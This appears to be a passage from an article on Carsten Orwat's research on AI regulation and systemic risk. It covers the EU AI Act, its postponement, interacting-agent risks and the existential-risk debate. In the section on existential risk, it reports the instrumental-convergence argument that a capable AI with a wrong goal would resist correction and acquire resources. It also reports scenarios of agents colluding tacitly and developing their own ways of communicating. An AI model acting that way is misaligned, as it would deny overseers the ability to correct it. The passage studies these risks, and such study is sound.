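The final Act addressed some of the criticism. It bans more practices than the 2021 proposal did, including certain kinds of predictive policing. The Act also requires some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public authorities, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, examining beforehand whom the system could harm and how. This moves part of the assessment from the company that sells a system to the organisation that knows where it will be used. But that organisation still has to decide for itself what dignity or fairness requires, so Orwat and colleagues count the assessment as a form of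 regulated self-regulation.

Another change went in the opposite direction by allowing a provider whose system falls into one of the listed high-risk areas to conclude that it poses no significant risk and so avoid most of the duties. In June 2023, the European Parliament had proposed general principles for AI systems at every level of risk, which would have brought the Act closer to a rights-based approach, but the negotiators dropped them. Ruschemeier and Bareis later examined the final text in *Searching for Harmonised Rules*. They see the Act partly as a reaction to the growing power of non-European platforms, and so not only as a means of protecting rights.

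The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a plan to simplify EU digital law (Euronews, 2025). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to ensure companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began.

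The delay supports the group's claim that the Act depends heavily on standards, since lawmakers postponed its central duties partly to wait for them. The delay does not show that the standards will be bad or that the people writing them will misinterpret fundamental rights.

The amendment also makes discrimination easier to measure. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The lender in the example would need such data, because it cannot compare two groups without knowing who belongs to them. Even with the data, the lender would have to choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

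## Systemic risks of AI and his present work

Most of Orwat's work on algorithms concerned the harm that a single system does to the people it assesses. Since 2024 he has studied harm that arises between systems, a concern he had already raised in his 2011 paper on critical infrastructures. He did this research in the ITAS project "Systemic and Existential Risks of AI", which Germany's federal research ministry funded in 2024 and 2025. He worked on systemic risks with Lucas Staab and Alexandros Gazos.

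Reinhard Heil, who also worked on the discrimination study, led a parallel subproject on whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, his group planned a literature study, a Delphi survey (which questions experts in several rounds), and interviews on what the results mean for Germany.

ITAS also paid for outside expertise, inviting bids by March 2025 for reports on interacting AI systems, environmental risks and the technical conditions for existential risk, at up to 70,000 euros each. In the call for the report on interacting systems, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, the group acknowledged that systemic risk still had no generally recognised definition.

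### Two meanings of systemic risk

According to ITAS's page *Lucas Staab, M.Sc*, Orwat, Staab and Gazos set out their approach in a 2026 preprint, *An approach to systemic risks of AI*, which relies on the concepts of emergence, collective action problems and externalities. They presented it that September in Kraków, at the conference of a European association for science and technology studies. Their conference abstract, *Does the focus on the existential risks of AI detract from attention*, describes systemic risks as threats to societal goals that come from complex interactions between different actors or AI systems. The damage appears at the level of a society or the whole world.

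The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more narrowly. It applies the term to general-purpose models, which other companies can build into many different products, and ties it to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

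Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this threshold can miss a small system embedded deep in critical infrastructure and include a large model that plays little part in society. They also ask why mass manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

Orwat and his co-authors object that the Act, as they read it, treats systemic risks as something an individual provider or user causes, for example by enabling an attack with biological weapons or a large cyberattack. A provider can test before release whether its model gives useful instructions for a weapon, but it can hardly test how thousands of products built on that model will affect each other.

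The Act's wording is broader than this contrast suggests. Its definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and mentions effects that spread along the value chain. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) followed that definition in a review of 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk, including structural discrimination. The two definitions therefore cover many of the same harms. They differ more over what causes those harms, and so over who could be expected to prevent them.

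The group's definition of systemic risk refers to threats to "societal goals", but it also leaves open which goals count and how much damage to them is too much. Deciding this raises the problem of normative ambiguity again. Orwat, Staab and Gazos gave a talk on normative questions about systemic risks in Regensburg in September 2026.

### Emergence, collective action and externalities

An effect is emergent if it arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from the parts separately. The Kraków abstract mentions several processes of this kind that the group believes are already visible, including self-amplifying feedback, failures that cascade along value chains, and damage from "transfers of proxies". The last term presumably means that a proxy moves from one decision into others. In the discrimination study, Orwat had described how a person can be refused a flat,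 a job and a loan because of the same unfavourable proxy.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that financial firms whose AI agents learned from overlapping data and similar models may adopt the same strategy without any agreement between them. If they all sell at once, the market may crash even if each sale is sensible on its own. Regulators have tools against such chain reactions, but they designed them for human failures. A British parliamentary committee has asked for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026.

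ITAS's call for the environmental report, *Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, lists both systemic externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision, and rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. For example, if a new model needs half the electricity per query but people send three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *Expert Assessment*, is probably the report that ITAS commissioned, since it covers the same subject under almost the same title.

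In a collective action problem, everyone does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. An invented example shows how this can combine with the other two ideas. Suppose ten companies publish AI-written text on the web and train their next models on text from the web. Checking its own text for errors would cost a company 100,000 euros. If it doesn't check, the errors make the web a worse source of training data, which costs each of the ten companies 20,000 euros.

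A company that skips the check saves 100,000 euros and bears only 20,000 euros of the damage. The other nine bear the remaining 180,000 euros, which is the externality. If all ten skip it, each saves 100,000 euros and loses 200,000. Yet no company gains by checking alone, because it would spend 100,000 euros to avoid 20,000 euros of damage. With *n* companies, where each skipped check saves a company *s* and does damage *d* to every company, the trap exists whenever *d* < *s* < *nd*.

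The effect is also emergent. The poorer data produce models that make more mistakes. The companies publish these mistakes, which makes the next round of data worse again. An inspector who visited one company would find a reasonable saving and a model that worked about as well as its competitors'. A rule for all ten would help. So would charging any company that published unchecked text more than 80,000 euros, since checking would then be cheaper. A regulator can use the economic concepts to identify cases in which better testing of each product would not be enough.

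### The Fraunhofer report on interacting AI

The loop in this example comes from *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a report that ITAS commissioned. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov did the analysis and wrote the report at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. Gazos and Orwat supervised the work.

Darius and colleagues started from the computer scientist Jochen Fromm's classification of emergent behaviour, which sorts systems by their feedback. In a mechanical clock, the parts move the hands without being changed by them. In other systems, the overall result acts back on the components. Such a system can settle down if some feedback reinforces a change and some dampens it. With only one kind of feedback, it can become unstable, and they see this structure as a potential source of systemic risk.

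If people correct a model's false statements before they reach the web, the web's quality can hold steady. But if programs collect everything unchecked as training data for the next model, errors may accumulate. The report's term for this is "collective quality deterioration".

More complicated systems have many feedback loops. The report's example is the echo chamber, a group whose members keep confirming each other's beliefs. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Larooij and Törnberg, who built a simple social network of AI agents, without human users or the recommendation software often blamed for polarisation, and found that opposing echo chambers still formed. This is better evidence than a thought experiment, though the network is much simpler than a real platform.

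The authors also surveyed published examples and wrote two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid that AI agents help to run and one about social welfare. The grid scenario covers price swings caused by trading agents that follow each other, tacit collusion (sellers keeping prices high without agreeing to), and agents that develop their own ways of communicating. The welfare scenario covers implicit social scoring, a rating of people that emerges from the agents' interaction. From the examples and scenarios, the authors derived a taxonomy of risks. They also invented a graphical notation, "Agentology", for drawing the systems in which the risks arise.

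Scenarios can reveal a route to harm that nobody had considered, but not how likely it is. Darius and colleagues describe their method as exploratory and their field as just beginning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls the possible risks of interaction between many agents poorly understood, and mentions Moltbook, an AI-built social media site, as a place where such interaction is largely unpredictable. The Kraków abstract describes feedback and cascades more confidently, as things "we are already observing", but gives no measurements for them.

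### Discrimination as a systemic risk

Whether discrimination can be systemic in this sense matters for Orwat's work as a whole. He addressed the link in 2024 in a joint talk in Heidelberg on algorithmic bias and the systemic risks of AI and platforms. Hacker and colleagues have explored the question further by testing the legal definitions against large-scale discrimination, AI's false statements and its environmental effects.

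They derive four criteria for systemic risk from older research on finance, nuclear safety and complex systems. Such a risk affects a large part of a system, may cause collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, may be irreversible, and spreads in ways that are hard to predict. They find systemic risks where many organisations depend on one model and where several similar models fail together. AI built into a large platform or a public institution, such as the police, can also create them.

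The lending software from the previous section shows why dependence on one model matters. It refused 10 per cent of the applicants who would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 such applicants each apply to five lenders. If the lenders use different software with unrelated errors, the chance that all five refuse the same person is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000, so practically everybody gets a loan somewhere. If all five use the same software and data, 100 people get no loan.

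The lenders issue 500 wrongful refusals in both cases, and an audit of any single lender would find the same error rate. Only an audit of all five together would reveal the 100 people whom every lender had wrongly refused. If these people came mostly from one ethnic group, the market would have excluded part of that group even though each lender's error rate looked tolerable.

Hacker and colleagues think another EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Its rules are based on a platform's reach, and require platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, among other things, their effects on fundamental rights and elections. But a credit model used by five banks is not a platform, so neither law's rules on systemic risk clearly cover it.

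Their approach is close to that of Orwat's group, which also counts the wide reach of a single provider as a possible source of systemic risk. Their criteria have the practical advantage that a regulator could go through them one by one. The ITAS group's economic concepts also explain why companies would create such a risk, because buying the same cheap and accurate model as everyone else is a sensible decision for each bank.

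### Existential risk and slow erosion

Orwat, Staab and Gazos ask in the title of their Kraków abstract whether the focus on existential risks draws attention away from systemic ones. They regard research on systemic risks as a complement to research on existential risks, and possibly as a link between the two subjects. Systemic risks to safety, security and the environment may be connected to existential risks. They leave open whether the same is true of risks to fundamental rights and democracy, but argue that research should give these no less attention, because such damage could become catastrophic through accumulation and erosion.

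*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops a similar idea. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken a society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. On the accumulative view, work on discrimination or disinformation could also reduce existential risk.

Heil's part of the project reached a much harsher judgment. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on AI as an existential risk. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries and kept 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and texts that did not fit. At least two of the three read each paper. They examined how the papers define AI, how the papers deal with time and probability, and which material and political conditions the papers consider.

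Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI through a contest with humans, or assume that machines will become conscious without explaining how. Calculations of dates and probabilities were common. One philosopher, for instance, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost no paper discussed chips, money, ownership or politics. They conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority.

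The argument for giving priority to loss of control does not depend on AI being conscious. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, an introduction for scientists and politicians, particularly in Germany and the EU, starts from the hypotheses that some kinds of AI are uncontrollable and that such a system would endanger humanity if it pursued the wrong goal. A common reason for expecting this is "instrumental convergence". Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal and acquires resources. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction. People could not learn from the mistake and try again, so the danger deserves attention even at a low probability.

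ITAS paid for an assessment of this argument. In the tender *Existential risk of AI: technical conditions*, Heil's group asked whether instrumental convergence is an assumption or follows from the structure of advanced systems, and how far existing technology already allows it.

The review is convincing about weak arguments in the journals it covers, but it is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a badly argued prediction can still be correct. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not include every view, and they cite an earlier finding that most of this debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. Part of their criticism is also out of date. They object that many authors simply assume accelerating progress, but by August 2026 the Singapore Consensus described AI developers' internal use of AI as pervasive, speeding up progress and automating oversight.

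Orwat's position is easier to reconcile with such developments because it does not depend on loss of control being implausible. Some experts even expect loss of control to result from interactions between AI systems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who suspects that people will lose track of millions of autonomous agents whose joint behaviour nobody intended. This is one expert's opinion, but it describes a systemic risk in Orwat's sense with a possibly existential outcome.

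The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the damage can be undone. A country can end a discriminatory practice or restore a weakened court, but nobody can reverse extinction. This favours giving loss of control priority when money and attention are scarce. Orwat's side can answer that erosion also damages the courts, parliaments and public debate needed to correct it. How often that damage becomes irreversible is an empirical question that the abstract does not address.

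### Generative AI and the control of behaviour

Orwat remains at ITAS, where he is a senior scientist, according to the IGI Global biography. In 2026 he has led a project with Staab on how governments and companies use generative AI to recognise, influence or control what people do. It continues the project on systemic and existential risks, again with funding from the federal research ministry. Staab works in ITAS's research group on digital technologies and societal change, which Linda Nierling heads, according to ITAS's *Dr. Linda Nierling*.

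ITAS's *Generative AI and changing human behavior* lists the techniques under study, including social scoring, personalised prices, political advertising aimed at small groups, the way an AI agent talks to its user, and "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. The DVD regional code from Orwat's early work made the unwanted act impossible. Many of the newer techniques leave people a choice but are meant to influence it, so the people concerned may not notice any rule.

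Orwat and Staab are examining the risks to dignity, privacy and equal treatment, as well as the danger that behaviour certain powerful actors consider desirable could become a standard for everyone. Such an influence could multiply because companies build the same generative models into many other systems. The project is also meant to review the existing rules and suggest where the state should act.

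Existing law may have difficulty with this. The Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium points out in *Collective Societal Risks* that regulators act mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. Recommending, ranking and nudging are often lawful, and any one instance may be trivial, yet repeated exposure can change the behaviour of a whole population. To intervene, legislators would have to define when ordinary persuasion becomes a harm to society.

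ITAS gives 2026 as both the start and the end of the project, and its description lists no publications or successor.
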